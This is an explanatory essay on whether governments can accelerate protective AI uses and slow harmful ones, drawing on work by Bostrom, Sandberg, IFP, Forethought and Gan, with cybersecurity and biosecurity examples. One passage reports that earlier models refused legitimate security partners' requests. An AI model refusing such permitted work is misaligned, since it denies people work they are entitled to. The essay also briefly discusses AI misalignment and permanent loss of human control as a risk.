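# Can governments speed up some uses of AI while slowing others?

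## What selective speeding and slowing would involve

Differential technology development means changing the timing of technologies so that those that reduce a risk arrive before those that increase it. A health ministry practises it when it funds vaccines but refuses to fund experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Applied to artificial intelligence (AI), it would mean that governments speed up systems that protect or heal people and slow down systems that help someone build a weapon or break into a hospital's computers. Supporters think officials can steer AI in this way. Some opponents expect officials to misjudge which technologies to speed up and which to slow. Others think helpful and harmful AI come from the same underlying technology, so only limits on AI in general would work.

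A technology is dual-use if people can use it for both benefit and harm, whatever its maker intended. For example, *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) describes how two researchers changed a program that searches for new medicines so that it rewarded toxicity instead of penalising it. Within hours, running on a 2015 laptop, it had listed over 40,000 toxins, some predicted to be more lethal than the nerve agent VX.

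Unlike a program that does only one job, a general-purpose AI model can do many unrelated tasks, so the same system serves both harmful and beneficial uses. A model that drafts marketing emails can also draft fraudulent ones, and the two may read much alike. A ministry that subsidises such a model subsidises all of its uses.

### Where the idea came from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the phrase "differential technological development" in *Existential Risks* (2002). He argued that if a technology is feasible and has large commercial potential, probably nobody can prevent its development, and someone will break any ban. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but a single violation might be fatal if the banned technology is a self-replicating machine that could consume the natural environment. People can still affect the rate at which technologies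 develop, and potentially their sequence. Bostrom therefore proposed to "retard the implementation of dangerous technologies and accelerate implementation of beneficial technologies", above all those that reduce the hazards of other technologies.

The proposal does not require stopping any technology permanently. Bostrom pointed out in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that the order would still matter even if every possible technology were bound to appear eventually. Protection should come before the threat or, failing that, as soon afterwards as possible. He also conceded that getting the order right is a difficult strategic task and is not a solution by itself where destruction remains easier than defence for long periods.

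In *Differential technology development* (2022), Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues brought the idea to research policymakers. Their model was clean energy, which governments advanced ahead of other technologies to curb climate change. In a summary posted with the preprint, they distinguish risk-increasing technologies from three kinds that counter them. A safety technology modifies the risky one, as carbon capture does for a coal plant. A defensive technology reduces the harm without changing the risky one. For example, encryption that quantum computers cannot break would protect secrets. A substitute, such as solar power, delivers the same benefit with less risk.

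Sandbrink and colleagues made more modest claims as they revised their paper. The first version of the preprint offered a "principle" of responsible innovation. By December 2023 they were calling it one lens among others, useful for generating options that would then need fuller consideration. The journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), dropped the old name. They look for technologies that reduce a specific risk, whereas Bostrom wanted to accelerate beneficial technologies in general. An AI that diagnoses a rare disease fits his proposal but has no obvious place in theirs. Politicians who talk about speeding up "good" AI usually mean both this kind of AI and the kind that reduces a specific risk.

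### The means of speeding and slowing

Governments can speed up a technology in several ways. Grants pay researchers in advance to work toward a chosen goal, while prizes pay only those who reach it. Procurement gives a firm its first large customer. For AI, a government can also provide computing power, since training and running large models takes specialised hardware that many researchers cannot get. It can also speed up approval so that, for example, a diagnostic tool reaches patients sooner.

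To slow a use of AI, governments can use funding bans, licences, export controls, liability and bans on particular uses. These differ mainly in whom they reach. A funding ban binds only those who want the money. In 1996 the US Congress barred federal funding for research that creates, destroys or harms human embryos. Private donors and individual states paid for embryonic stem-cell work instead, as Anders Sandberg recounts in a 2024 chapter also called *Differential Technology Development*. A licensing requirement binds everyone in the country who wants to do the licensed activity. Export controls reach foreigners through domestic sellers. In October 2022, for example, the US government restricted sales of AI chips to China, partly over surveillance and human rights abuses. Liability works through financial incentives. American law lets credit-card holders dispute fraudulent charges above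 $50, which gives banks a reason to invest in security. Governments can also ban a use before it begins, as they did in 1995 when they agreed to prohibit lasers designed to blind soldiers.

Speeding has practical advantages over slowing. Sandberg observes that one willing funder is enough to start a protective project, even if every other funder wrongly turns it down. Slowing needs near-unanimity, because a single developer who misjudges the danger can release the technology to everyone. Researchers also welcome new funding and resent cuts. These advantages matter little if the subsidised work turns out to be the dangerous work.

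### Four places to draw the line

Each of these measures requires officials to distinguish what they want more of from what they want less of. They can apply that distinction to research, trained models, access to those models, or how people use them.

An AI that finds flaws in software can help both defenders and attackers. A flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider do something the owner never allowed, such as read private files. Defenders and attackers do the same work to find one. A defender then writes a repair, while an attacker writes an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the mistake. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, said of its Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 that the abilities that make such a model dangerous in the wrong hands also make it invaluable for finding and fixing flaws.

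Under a rule about research, funders would back or refuse projects based on what the researchers propose to do. A science agency could favour automatic repair of software flaws and refuse grants for automatic exploit-writing. But defenders write exploits too. Companies hire testers to attack their own networks, and a researcher may write a small exploit to prove that a flaw is real. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report on how to give defenders better AI than attackers, describes significant overlap between offensive and defensive skills. A broadly worded refusal would therefore block some harmless work. It could also miss the work that worried its drafters. Mythos is a general-purpose model, as Willison (2026) noted when Anthropic announced it, so it could have been developed without anyone applying for a grant to build a hacking tool.

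Governments could decide which trained models to restrict by testing what each one can do. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, has a scale for cyber skills that runs from 0 (none) to 6 (those of a well-resourced state). *Asymmetry by Design* advises developers to rate a model by its highest score in any area, so a model with a 2 for one skill and a 5 for another counts as a 5. A rule might then forbid anyone to release a level-5 model with open weights, which would let anyone download, run and alter its trained parameters. Officials would also have to specify which tools testers may attach to the model. When researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic added supporting software to existing models, the models completed complex attack sequences that they could not complete without it. Even a perfect test could not separate defensive uses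 from offensive ones, because it measures skill, which defenders want as much as attackers do.

Tiered access sets limits by user rather than by model, giving approved users stronger capabilities than the general public. The rules must specify who qualifies, who checks them, what each tier unlocks and what happens to users who abuse their access. One sample scheme in *Asymmetry by Design* gives makers of operating systems and security products nearly unrestricted use. Start-ups and independent researchers may write exploits that demonstrate a flaw but not detailed plans for attacking a named target. Everyone else gets a version with safeguards against dual-use tasks.

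Companies have already tried this. Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos in April 2026 through Project Glasswing, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that they had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic then admitted about 150 more organisations, subject to its requirements. OpenAI opened its GPT-5.4-Cyber model to vetted users, also in April. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*, OpenAI's stated aim was to use identity checks and objective criteria so that legitimate defenders of all sizes could qualify. That aim matters because a short list of trusted firms leaves out the water utilities, schools and clinics that attackers already favour and that can least afford other help. Approved users also become targets, because anyone who steals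 their login gains the same access. Restricting access also works only if the developer keeps the model on its own machines, since it can't control who uses the model once the parameters are public.

Governments can forbid a harmful use of a tool without restricting the tool itself. American law has taken this approach to software flaws for decades, punishing unauthorised access to a computer network with up to ten years in prison. The test is whether the owner gave permission, which courts can establish afterwards. An AI developer who wants to prevent unauthorised access in advance has less evidence. Anderljung and Hazell give the example of a user who asks for the most effective ways to hack a given network. A criminal and the network's own security staff might type the same words. Filters that assess each request separately will therefore allow some harmful requests and block some legitimate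 ones. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that some of OpenAI's security partners had met unwanted refusals from earlier models. Monitoring a user's behaviour over many requests gives better evidence but leaves the user with less privacy.

The later a government intervenes, the more its enforcers know. Anderljung and Hazell would therefore generally prefer to act on harm or punish it afterwards, and would restrict capabilities only where those responses fall short, where the possible harm is large, or where a restriction would barely affect good uses. But late intervention works least well against the people who cause most concern, such as a foreign intelligence service that no court can reach.

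### Five tests of a workable policy

Sandbrink and colleagues set two conditions for their approach: somebody must be able to anticipate or identify a technology's effects, and somebody must be able to alter its timing. They judged that both are sometimes possible. "Sometimes" leaves a good deal open, and the history of earlier controls suggests dividing the conditions more finely. A selective policy is workable to the extent that:

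1. officials can apply the line before anyone knows the results of the work;
2. they have authority over the people who do the work;
3. the measure changes the pace of the technology;
4. little good work disappears along with the bad;
5. the rule keeps up with the technology.

According to Sandberg, a technology's dangers are easiest to foresee when they come from one of its defining features, as with an experiment meant to make a virus spread better, or when the technology improves by small steps or spreads slowly. General-purpose technologies are harder to predict because their effects are many and indirect. Even specialists can miss an application. Soviet military censors saw no reason to withhold Pyotr Ufimtsev's work on surfaces that reflect no radar, and American engineers used it to design a stealth bomber. Opinions about which technologies protect us also change. Bostrom's 2002 list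 of technologies to promote included superintelligence, a form of AI far more capable than people, because he expected it to help against other dangers. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, suspects that few people would now class work on it as protective.

Governments have the most control over a technology when the work needs large, expensive and visible facilities and one body makes the decision, and much less when the technology moves easily. In the 1990s the US government tried to limit the spread of strong encryption through export controls, and largely failed because computer code crosses borders so easily. Some AI work fits the first case and some fits the second. Building a foundation model, the broad kind on which others build products, takes a great deal of money and computing power, but adapting an existing one to find flaws takes a fraction of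 that.

Even a government with full authority may speed up or slow the wrong activity. Sandberg notes that decades of drug prohibition drastically reduced scientific research on the drugs, while production and use remained widespread. Researchers are easier to restrict than smugglers because they work in the open and obey the law. Restricted work may also continue with another funder, in another country or under another label, which is known as displacement.

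For the loss of good work there is a rough arithmetic. Anderljung and Hazell multiply two ratios. One compares the total harm of the misuses with the total benefit of the uses. The other compares how strongly the restriction hits misuse with how strongly it hits use:

(harm of misuse ÷ benefit of use) × (effect on misuse ÷ effect on use)

Suppose that a flaw-finding model gets one malicious request for every hundred legitimate ones, and that each malicious request does fifty times as much harm as a legitimate one does good. The first ratio, total harm to total benefit, is then 0.5. If a filter blocks 80% of malicious requests and 10% of legitimate ones, the second ratio, between those two shares, is 8. The product is 4, so the filter prevents four units of harm for each unit of benefit it destroys. If it blocked half of the legitimate requests, the product would fall to 0.8 and the filter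 would do more harm than good. Displacement also lowers the product, which would fall from 4 to 2 for the original filter if half of the blocked attackers switched to another model. Nobody knows the real inputs this precisely, but the calculation shows which facts officials would need.

*Asymmetry by Design* recommends continually reassessing the tiers, partly because open-source models follow just behind the most advanced ones. Anthropic expected abilities like those of Mythos to spread soon, possibly to people not committed to using them safely. If it is right, restricting a single model gives defenders a head start of uncertain length. The value of that head start depends on how many of the 10,000 flaws they repair before attackers can find them too.

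## The case for steering AI toward protective uses

Supporters of steering want governments to create head starts like this one deliberately. Their case rests on four claims: the order in which technologies arrive affects how much harm they do, people can foresee some of the effects, governments can change the timing, and even a small change in timing is worthwhile if no technology is stopped permanently.

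### Why the order matters

Europeans crossed the oceans centuries before anyone had vaccines or antibiotics. Sandberg sees no strong reason why the technologies had to arrive in that order, and he thinks that developing the medicines first and ocean travel later would have prevented massive epidemics in the Americas.

Technologies that arrive early also shape later ones, because they attract investment, set standards and influence regulation. If protection comes late, engineers may have to add it to a finished system. In the 1960s the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from using the weapon without a code. According to Sandberg, the military resented them, installation lagged for years, and someone may have deliberately set the codes to all zeros.

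The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American policy institute, argues in *Preparing for Launch* (2025) that the order in which abilities are developed matters especially for AI. Many dangerous AI abilities have a protective counterpart. For example, AI that could help design a deadly virus could also help health agencies spot an outbreak. AI also improves fastest where training data are plentiful and physical obstacles are few, as in protein design. A government might therefore be able to make a protective ability appear before its dangerous counterpart by releasing the right dataset.

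### What officials can foresee

Sandbrink and colleagues claim only that people can sometimes foresee a technology's effects and control its timing. That may be enough for a research funder, who needs to find only some technologies with clear effects. Physicists knew long before anyone built a nuclear bomb that it would be far more destructive than a conventional one, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones. Sandberg thinks it was equally foreseeable that large language models would enable new scams, since they extended abilities that earlier language software had.

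IFP proposes three signs that AI will change a field early: a model can readily process the field's knowledge, people can check solutions quickly, and users can apply the results without delay. Software does well on all three, while particle physics does badly because its data come from slow and expensive experiments. IFP therefore expected both automated hacking and automated repair to come early, which fits what Mythos did in 2026. The prediction was fairly safe, though, since AI was already writing a good deal of software at the time.

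Longer-range forecasts have a poor record. IFP notes that the mathematician John von Neumann foresaw the danger of climate change in 1955 but also expected cheap nuclear energy and widespread geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. The chips that train today's AI models descend from video game hardware.

IFP proposes that governments watch for early signs of a new AI ability and use the time before it becomes widely available to prepare. If an unreleased model showed new skill with biological weapons, a government could stockpile protective equipment and start testing wastewater for unfamiliar pathogens. Sometimes a government should wait for better technology. In 2025, proving mathematically that all the software in critical infrastructure was secure would have been prohibitively expensive, but better models might suddenly make it affordable. Meanwhile, officials could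 fix the slow purchasing rules that would delay the new software.

### Three kinds of protective technology

Safety, defensive and substitute technologies differ in whose cooperation they need. A safety technology changes the risky system itself, so it helps only if the people who build or run that system adopt it. One example is using AI to research why models behave as they do and how to control them. In *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), the research organisation Forethought argues that if developers automate this research early enough, safety methods might keep up as systems become more complex. Developers would still have to use those methods, and the history of permissive action links suggests that they may not.

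Defensive technologies don't require cooperation from whoever creates the threat. A hospital can use AI to repair its software whether or not any AI developer has made hacking harder. Defences can also be useful when they arrive late, as Sandbrink and colleagues note in their summary of the preprint. Seat belts and airbags, for example, save lives even though cars were common long before either was introduced.

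A substitute does the same job with less risk, but it has to win users from the riskier product. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) gives a possible example involving AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. Developers can build an agent by placing a language model inside ordinary software that guides it through separate steps, which people can inspect. They can also train the whole agent at once to succeed at the task, but they may then be less able to see how it plans. Forethought would favour the first design because it is more transparent. It concedes that wealthy companies may determine which design wins, and that promoting a whole way of building AI could speed up AI in general more than promoting one application would.

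Sandberg borrows three tests of whether a technical fix is likely to work. It should act directly on the cause of the problem, people should be able to agree on whether it has worked, and it should improve on an existing technology. Automatic software repair passes all three because a patch removes the flaw, a tester can retry the old attack, and programmers have written patches for decades. AI for philosophy, which Forethought also wants to accelerate, does much worse. Forethought hopes it would help people avoid catastrophic moral errors, but people who disagree about morality will also disagree about whether it has succeeded.

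### How governments could change the timing

The usual precedent is Operation Warp Speed, an American programme that IFP says helped produce a COVID-19 vaccine in nine months, more than ten times the normal speed. Sandberg is wary of two older popular examples, the Manhattan Project and the Moon landings, because a superpower in an arms race spent a noticeable part of its budget on each.

Steering an AI application need not cost so much. Forethought identifies several inputs that a funder could supply:

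- data, such as a collection of past decision-making errors for training an AI adviser to catch them;
- tests that score performance, which give developers a target and can provide automatic feedback during training;
- supporting software that gets more out of an existing model;
- computing power, which will matter more as AI does more of the research;
- help with adoption, such as a better interface or privacy protections that persuade cautious institutions to use the tool.

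IFP has gathered more specific proposals in *The Launch Sequence*, and in January 2026 it invited others to submit their own. It looks for projects that companies are unlikely to take on without prompting and that someone could complete or fully set up by 2030. Herbie Bradley and Girish Sastry propose using AI to rewrite critical open-source code so that a common class of attacks no longer works. Simon Grimm wants to collect the genetic data that AI would need to detect new outbreaks reliably. Maxwell Tabarrok proposes a database of a million peptides, short chains of the building blocks of proteins, to train AI that designs antibiotics.

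Tabarrok's database would help fight a disease problem that exists even without AI. IFP includes such projects because it thinks differential technology development concentrates too much on new risks. It cites Jacob Trefethen, a global health grantmaker, who estimates that a set of achievable medical technologies, including malaria vaccines and a tuberculosis vaccine for adults, would save about 3.6 million lives a year. IFP's criticism applies more to Sandbrink and colleagues' version of differential technology development than to Bostrom's, which is broader.

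Some economists apply similar reasoning to jobs. Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, wants governments to favour AI that assists workers over AI that replaces them. He and Simon Johnson argued in *Power and Progress* (2023) that companies can choose between the two, and that tax systems encourage replacement by taxing labour more heavily than machines. Their remedies include changing those taxes and subsidising technology that makes workers more useful. Officials would often struggle to tell which kind they were subsidising, because the same software can do both. For example, a program that lets one accountant do the work of three assists that accountant and replaces the other two.

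### Directing computing power

Governments can also steer AI through the computing power it needs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) welcomes efforts to give universities and non-profit organisations more computing power, but suggests that allocating it to particular protective technologies might achieve more. For instance, governments could subsidise the cost of running defensive AI, and require developers who build defensive systems with subsidised computing power to make them open source.

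Sastry and colleagues had a further reason for using large data centres this way. Better algorithms and cheaper chips mean that any given ability takes less computing power each year. An ability that needs a large, visible data centre today may eventually run on hardware that no government could practically supervise. They wanted to use the data centres, which are more powerful and easier to supervise, to build defences against what people will later do with smaller machines.

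Sastry and colleagues also described a much stronger measure, in which governments could buy most or all of the leading AI chips and release them at a chosen pace, perhaps filling half of each order and holding the rest for at least six months. Governments could lease the held chips in the meantime for graphics or less risky AI projects. The reserve would be expensive, and its chips would lose value in storage. It would also give its managers extraordinary power over an entire field, and the researchers left open whether anyone should have that power.

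Later proposals set aside a share of each developer's computing power. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) examines a proposal from the AI Futures Project that would guarantee minimum shares for customers and for safety research. Its main weakness is enforcement. Inspectors can count chips, and cloud companies can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one. It is harder to tell safety research from research that makes models more capable, and legitimate safety research can also improve capabilities.

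### What a small shift is worth

Forethought doubts that anyone could bring an important AI application forward by decades. The most obviously profitable ones might arrive only weeks or a few months sooner, because companies will soon build them anyway. Neglected applications could perhaps be brought forward by many months or even years. IFP estimated in 2025 that technical research on preventing AI misuse and misalignment (AI pursuing goals its developers did not intend) received roughly $100 million a year, so a modest grant programme could noticeably increase that funding.

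Even a small speedup can let defenders get a tool before attackers do. Suppose attackers will get a new hacking tool in twelve months and defenders will get the matching repair tool in fourteen. If a subsidy brings the repair tool forward by three months, defenders will have it one month before the attack tool arrives instead of two months after. Each month matters more because AI is improving so quickly that models built a few months apart can differ greatly in ability.

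Gan models a larger example, in which the danger is that people permanently lose control of AI. A developer takes 18 months to advance from AI that automates programming to AI that outperforms top experts. The developer normally devotes 50% of its computing power to building more capable models, 5% to safety research and 45% to serving customers. Safety research adds to knowledge that reduces the danger in every later month, so earlier research reduces it for longer.

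Gan then moves computing power from customers to safety research, especially early on. Customers lose 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received over the 18 months, or about two months' worth. The shift does not delay any new abilities. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in a version that starts from a lower risk. That probability is 1 − e^(−*H*), where *H* is the total danger over the period, and *H* falls by a little under half in both versions. These results depend on assumptions about the starting probabilities and the effectiveness of safety research.

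### Nielsen's doubts

Nielsen questions whether people can sort technologies into protective and dangerous ones. When he raises unclear cases, many people say the answer is obvious, but they disagree about what it is. Some say a device connecting the brain to a computer is obviously defensive, because it might help people keep up with advanced AI. Others call it obviously offensive, because a company or government could use it to influence its wearer.

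Ronald Reagan's proposed missile shield is harder to classify. It would have protected Americans from nuclear attack, but many analysts thought a country safe from retaliation would be more likely to strike first. Even vaccines can help an attacker who gives them to one population and withholds them from another. Nielsen still considers vaccines protective overall, but he worries that funders who rely on poor definitions of what is protective will create more problems than they solve.

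Sandberg replies to this kind of worry that people often disagree about a technology's overall effects but less often about what would make it safer. He also advises funders to look for technologies with direct effects. Neither point shows that the missile shield would be safe. It acts directly on missiles, but the danger comes from how its owner and its rivals would respond. AI that repairs a hospital's software gives nobody a reason to attack first. A military that secured its own networks while collecting ways to break into a rival's would be much closer to Reagan's shield, even if it used the same AI.

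Forethought and IFP would limit such errors by favouring shorter horizons and revising their plans as AI changes. Nielsen similarly concludes that funders should regularly reassess whether a line of work is protective, using independent evaluations from varied sources.

Despite his doubts, Nielsen wants far more protective work. Markets supply safety well when customers suffer visible harm. After three de Havilland Comets, the first commercial jets, crashed within a year, rival manufacturers quickly learned to build safer aircraft. Markets do much worse when the harm is delayed or hard to measure, or when it falls on other people. Early detection of a pandemic benefits almost everyone, so no single customer has much reason to pay for it. Governments therefore have a reason to pay for it, even if they can't classify every technology correctly.

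### Why many supporters prefer speeding to slowing

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed speeding up defences in his 2023 essay *My Techno-Optimism*, an approach that became known as defensive acceleration. According to IFP, he feared both that new technologies could lead to disaster and that the response to them could destroy democracy or concentrate power. Bostrom had suggested in 2019 that widely available destructive technologies might require ubiquitous surveillance or a single world order. Buterin wanted research on defences that would make such central control unnecessary.

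Forethought prefers speeding up protective uses of AI to slowing other uses, for practical reasons similar to Sandberg's. Speeding up creates fewer opponents and doesn't require waiting for a consensus. Slowing is also hard to sustain in a competitive market, because if one developer gives up a profitable project, another may take it over.

The market can also cancel out efforts to speed up a tool. If a government pays for a tool that companies were about to build, they may spend their own money elsewhere, and the tool arrives at about the same time. The subsidy could also speed up AI in general. Forethought thinks this risk is small for a negotiation assistant, which has little to do with core AI research, but more serious for tools that automate research, because progress in one field may spread to others.

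In Gan's main scenario, also allowing cuts to research on more capable models lowers the probability of catastrophe by less than one further percentage point. Refusing to slow anything would do more harm if customers have already given up a lot of computing power or if that research uses a larger share of it. In one leading developer's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of spending on computing power went to something other than serving paying customers. Using those figures, Gan finds that slowing the research would harm customers less than taking more computing power from them.

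Speeding up defences alone looks weakest in biology. IFP thinks faster defence may be enough in cybersecurity, where defenders can deploy new AI about as quickly as attackers. An engineered virus, however, could spread faster than anyone could produce vaccines or install germ-killing ultraviolet lamps. IFP therefore also wants companies that sell custom-made DNA to check who their customers are and what they are buying. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, are pessimistic about defensive acceleration because biological weapons appear much easier to make than to defend against. Nielsen would also keep bans as an option. He compares them to the locks on his house, which won't stop a determined burglar but are still worth having.

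## The case against choosing among AI technologies in advance

People who oppose steering object to governments deciding in advance which AI technologies should come sooner and which later. They often agree that AI can do great harm and that some AI protects people. They give four reasons for their objection: the course of technology is largely fixed, officials know too little to choose well, lobbyists and politicians would distort the choice, and AI is too general to sort into good and bad kinds. Few writers accept all four. Someone who thinks the course of technology is fixed, for example, has little reason to fear that a lobbyist will change it.

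### Inevitable technologies

In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), Bostrom proposed the Technological Completion Conjecture, which holds that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that possible technologies could provide, unless they effectively stop developing science and technology. He argues that neglected capabilities become easier to reach. Better instruments and wider knowledge may open an indirect route, or make the direct route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. Sandberg gives the example of Charles Babbage, who conceived a programmable mechanical calculator in the 1820s. Engineers had built most of it by 1991.

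Bostrom acknowledged that the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult to achieve with any amount of work, or people might never happen to develop the one technology that would provide it.

In *The future of AI is already written* (2025), an essay for the company Mechanize, Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil went much further, arguing that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies "in roughly the same order" whatever anyone chooses now. Each invention depends on earlier ones, and once those exist, somebody usually takes the next step soon. In 1886, Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way to smelt aluminium. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. When the Aztecs and the Spanish met, their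 peoples had been separated for over 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, rectangular street grids, currency and professional armies.

On this view, people then adopt whichever of the possible technologies is most profitable. A worker with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, whereas a manufacturer could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms. Barnett and colleagues conclude that AI that replaces workers will eventually outcompete AI that assists them. If they are right, Acemoglu's policy of favouring AI that assists workers could only delay this. They also welcome full automation, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to join Mechanize and hasten it.

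Bostrom's conjecture is compatible with steering. It implies that attackers will eventually get a new hacking tool and defenders will get the matching repair tool, but not which side will get its tool first or how long the other will wait. Bostrom himself wrote that people might obtain some capabilities sooner by choosing where to direct research funding.

Governments could not steer AI if Mechanize's claim about order held for every pair of technologies, but the evidence supports it mainly where one invention requires another, as telescopes require lenses. Sandberg observes that many technologies develop slowly and independently, so their order is highly contingent. Some, such as semaphore systems for sending messages over long distances, are known but unused for a long time until somebody invests in them, and a list of simultaneous inventions leaves these cases out.

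Two of the essay's own examples also show how much timing can vary. Hernán Cortés arrived in Mexico with steel and gunpowder, which the Aztecs lacked. Ten thousand years of similar development had still left a gap that helped decide a war. Barnett and colleagues estimate that enough computing power to train GPT-4 became available around 2020, two years before OpenAI trained it, and that delay is longer than many of the head starts that supporters of steering hope for.

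Barnett and colleagues concede that people may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use, and differential technology development needs only a delay. Replying in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, Kulveit adds that humanity's ability to coordinate could change, in which case past failures would be a poor guide to what governments can do later.

The determinists' better argument concerns demand. Barnett and colleagues think restraint fails when a technology quickly gives its adopters an overwhelming economic or military advantage. Americans could nearly abandon nuclear power because coal, gas and dams also produce electricity. Nuclear weapons had no comparable substitute, and many countries built them despite international efforts to stop their spread. Restraint seems to have worked for human cloning, but a country that cloned people would wait decades or even centuries for a meaningful advantage.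 Sandberg, who favours steering, agrees that the bans on cloning succeeded because few people wanted it. The bans are therefore weak evidence about whether governments could restrain AI, which many countries and companies want badly.

In *Regulating AI Development*, Koonin (2026), a former under secretary for science at the US Department of Energy, adds that cheating would be hard to detect. Nuclear inspectors can visit enrichment plants and count materials, but to an outside observer, training a 70-billion-parameter model on rented computers looks the same as forecasting the weather. Restraint would also be harder politically than giving up a weapon. Governments would be asking citizens to forgo better cancer diagnosis and higher crop yields, and doctors and farmers would press governments to lift the restrictions.

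These are good reasons to doubt that governments could slow a widely wanted kind of AI, even for a few months, since the temptation to cheat starts immediately. They give much less reason to doubt that governments could speed something up, because that doesn't require rivals to agree.

### Choosing too early or too late

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what became known as the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change its course easily but don't know what it will do. By the time they know, businesses, habits and laws have grown up around it, and changing course is slow and expensive.

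AI developers cannot always tell officials what a new model will do because, according to *Radical Optionality*, AI systems may have capabilities that even their creators do not know about at first. But waiting is also risky. The research organisation New America warns in *Complexity and Global AI Governance* that governments may prioritise AI's risks only after society has come to rely on it too much to change course. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) report in *Load-Bearing* that AI is rapidly becoming integral to the core functioning of critical infrastructure in the United States, and that adoption is growing faster than the ability to guard against the risks.

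In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the American policy researcher Dean Ball gives an example of officials defining their target too early. He describes laws and proposals that single out the most advanced models by a technical threshold, such as the computing power used to train them. Developers then introduced reasoning models, which gain much of their ability from further training after the main run. Many of the thresholds would have missed these models, although they were plainly among the most advanced. Ball follows the economist Friedrich Hayek in preferring rules that establish a process for handling problems over rules that aim at a particular outcome.

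Bostrom concedes that steering makes little sense if the effects of every invention are a complete surprise, but officials sometimes have good clues. One of his examples is laser isotope separation, a way of enriching uranium. Any method that needs less energy or a smaller plant makes it easier for more countries to build nuclear weapons, and slightly cheaper nuclear power would hardly make up for that. Officials can work this out before anyone builds a plant. They have far fewer clues about the effects of a general-purpose model. The dilemma is therefore a stronger objection to choosing among such models than to refusing a grant for a project whose purpose is dangerous.

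The dilemma is also a problem for critics who would wait until harm occurs. If hospitals and power companies come to depend on a system before anyone understands its effects, most remedies available to a court or regulator afterwards will be expensive. Collingridge's reasoning supports making reversible decisions, but it does not by itself support leaving developers alone.

### Who would decide what counts as harmful

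Even if officials could tell which uses of AI were harmful, they might still apply the label "harmful" to serve somebody else's interests. Economists call it regulatory capture when firms shape the rules that govern them to serve their own business interests. This can happen without bribery, because firms in a technical field usually know more than the regulator, who finds it hard not to defer to them.

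Ball worries more about the professions whose work AI could do than about technology companies, which he thinks have seldom lobbied in recent decades for rules to keep out competitors. Teachers, doctors, lawyers, bankers and media companies include some of the most powerful interest groups in American politics. A single regulator with authority over all advanced AI would give each of them a place to lobby for delay. They might demand, for instance, that a licensed professional review any AI output that competes with the profession's work. Patients or clients would then pay for the review whether or not it made them safer.

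Industries sought bans on competing products long before AI. Canada prohibited margarine from 1886 to 1949, largely because the dairy industry lobbied for it. Sandberg also mentions bills in the US Congress to outlaw the phonograph and the video recorder, with music or film companies among the main supporters. The bills failed or led only to taxes on recording media that went to those industries. Companies seeking such protection often claimed to be defending the public interest.

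In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see existing arrangements being protected in a similar way today. They cite bans on legal advice from AI, and resistance to self-driving cars even though the cars are safer than human drivers.

Politicians can misuse the label too. Two of the same researchers, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, give examples in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to share any bomb-making information online. The version that became law covered only people who knowingly helped a crime by giving such instructions. Kapoor and Narayanan also point out that the US government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals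 court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) traces that dispute to Anthropic's request for assurances that nobody would use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans.

Ball's case rests on economic theory and on the behaviour of interest groups in other fields, with no measurements of lobbying over AI. He accepts that capture threatens any regulation of almost any technology, so it would threaten his own proposals too. Subsidies are also vulnerable, because once money is available for "defensive" AI, companies have a reason to get their products classified that way. A government could reduce this danger by offering a prize for a result that an outsider can check, such as a working fix for a known class of software flaw, because officials would then have less discretion over who gets the money.

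### AI as a general capability

The last of the four arguments compares AI with electricity or the telephone network. Someone may use the telephone to defraud thousands of people, but the victims can't sue the telephone company. Ball thinks advanced AI will become a similar foundation for other activities. He imagines a world of apes in which somebody finds a spring whose water gives anyone who drinks it human intelligence. If the seller of the water had to pay for all the harm that the apes later did with their intelligence, nobody could afford to sell it.

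On this view, laws should address what people do with AI and who is hurt, not whether intelligence itself is protective or dangerous. Fraud, for example, is a crime whether a person or a model writes the fraudulent letter. Koonin distinguishes between developing AI and using it domestically. He thinks governments can feasibly regulate its use in hiring, lending, medical diagnosis and policing, and notes that the European Union's AI Act and several American states already do so. He does not think any country can control which capabilities exist worldwide.

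Ball nevertheless finds rules about use insufficient. Some require companies to complete risk assessments before they use AI at all, which burdens firms throughout the economy without telling them how to use it responsibly. Others punish harm after it occurs. If criminals used AI agents to commit 10,000 frauds in a day, the police would have to pursue each one, while the developer might have no duty to prevent the next 10,000. Ball thinks the developer could often stop such crimes more cheaply. He would therefore regulate the companies that build the most advanced models, covering their research and security practices as well as the models themselves.

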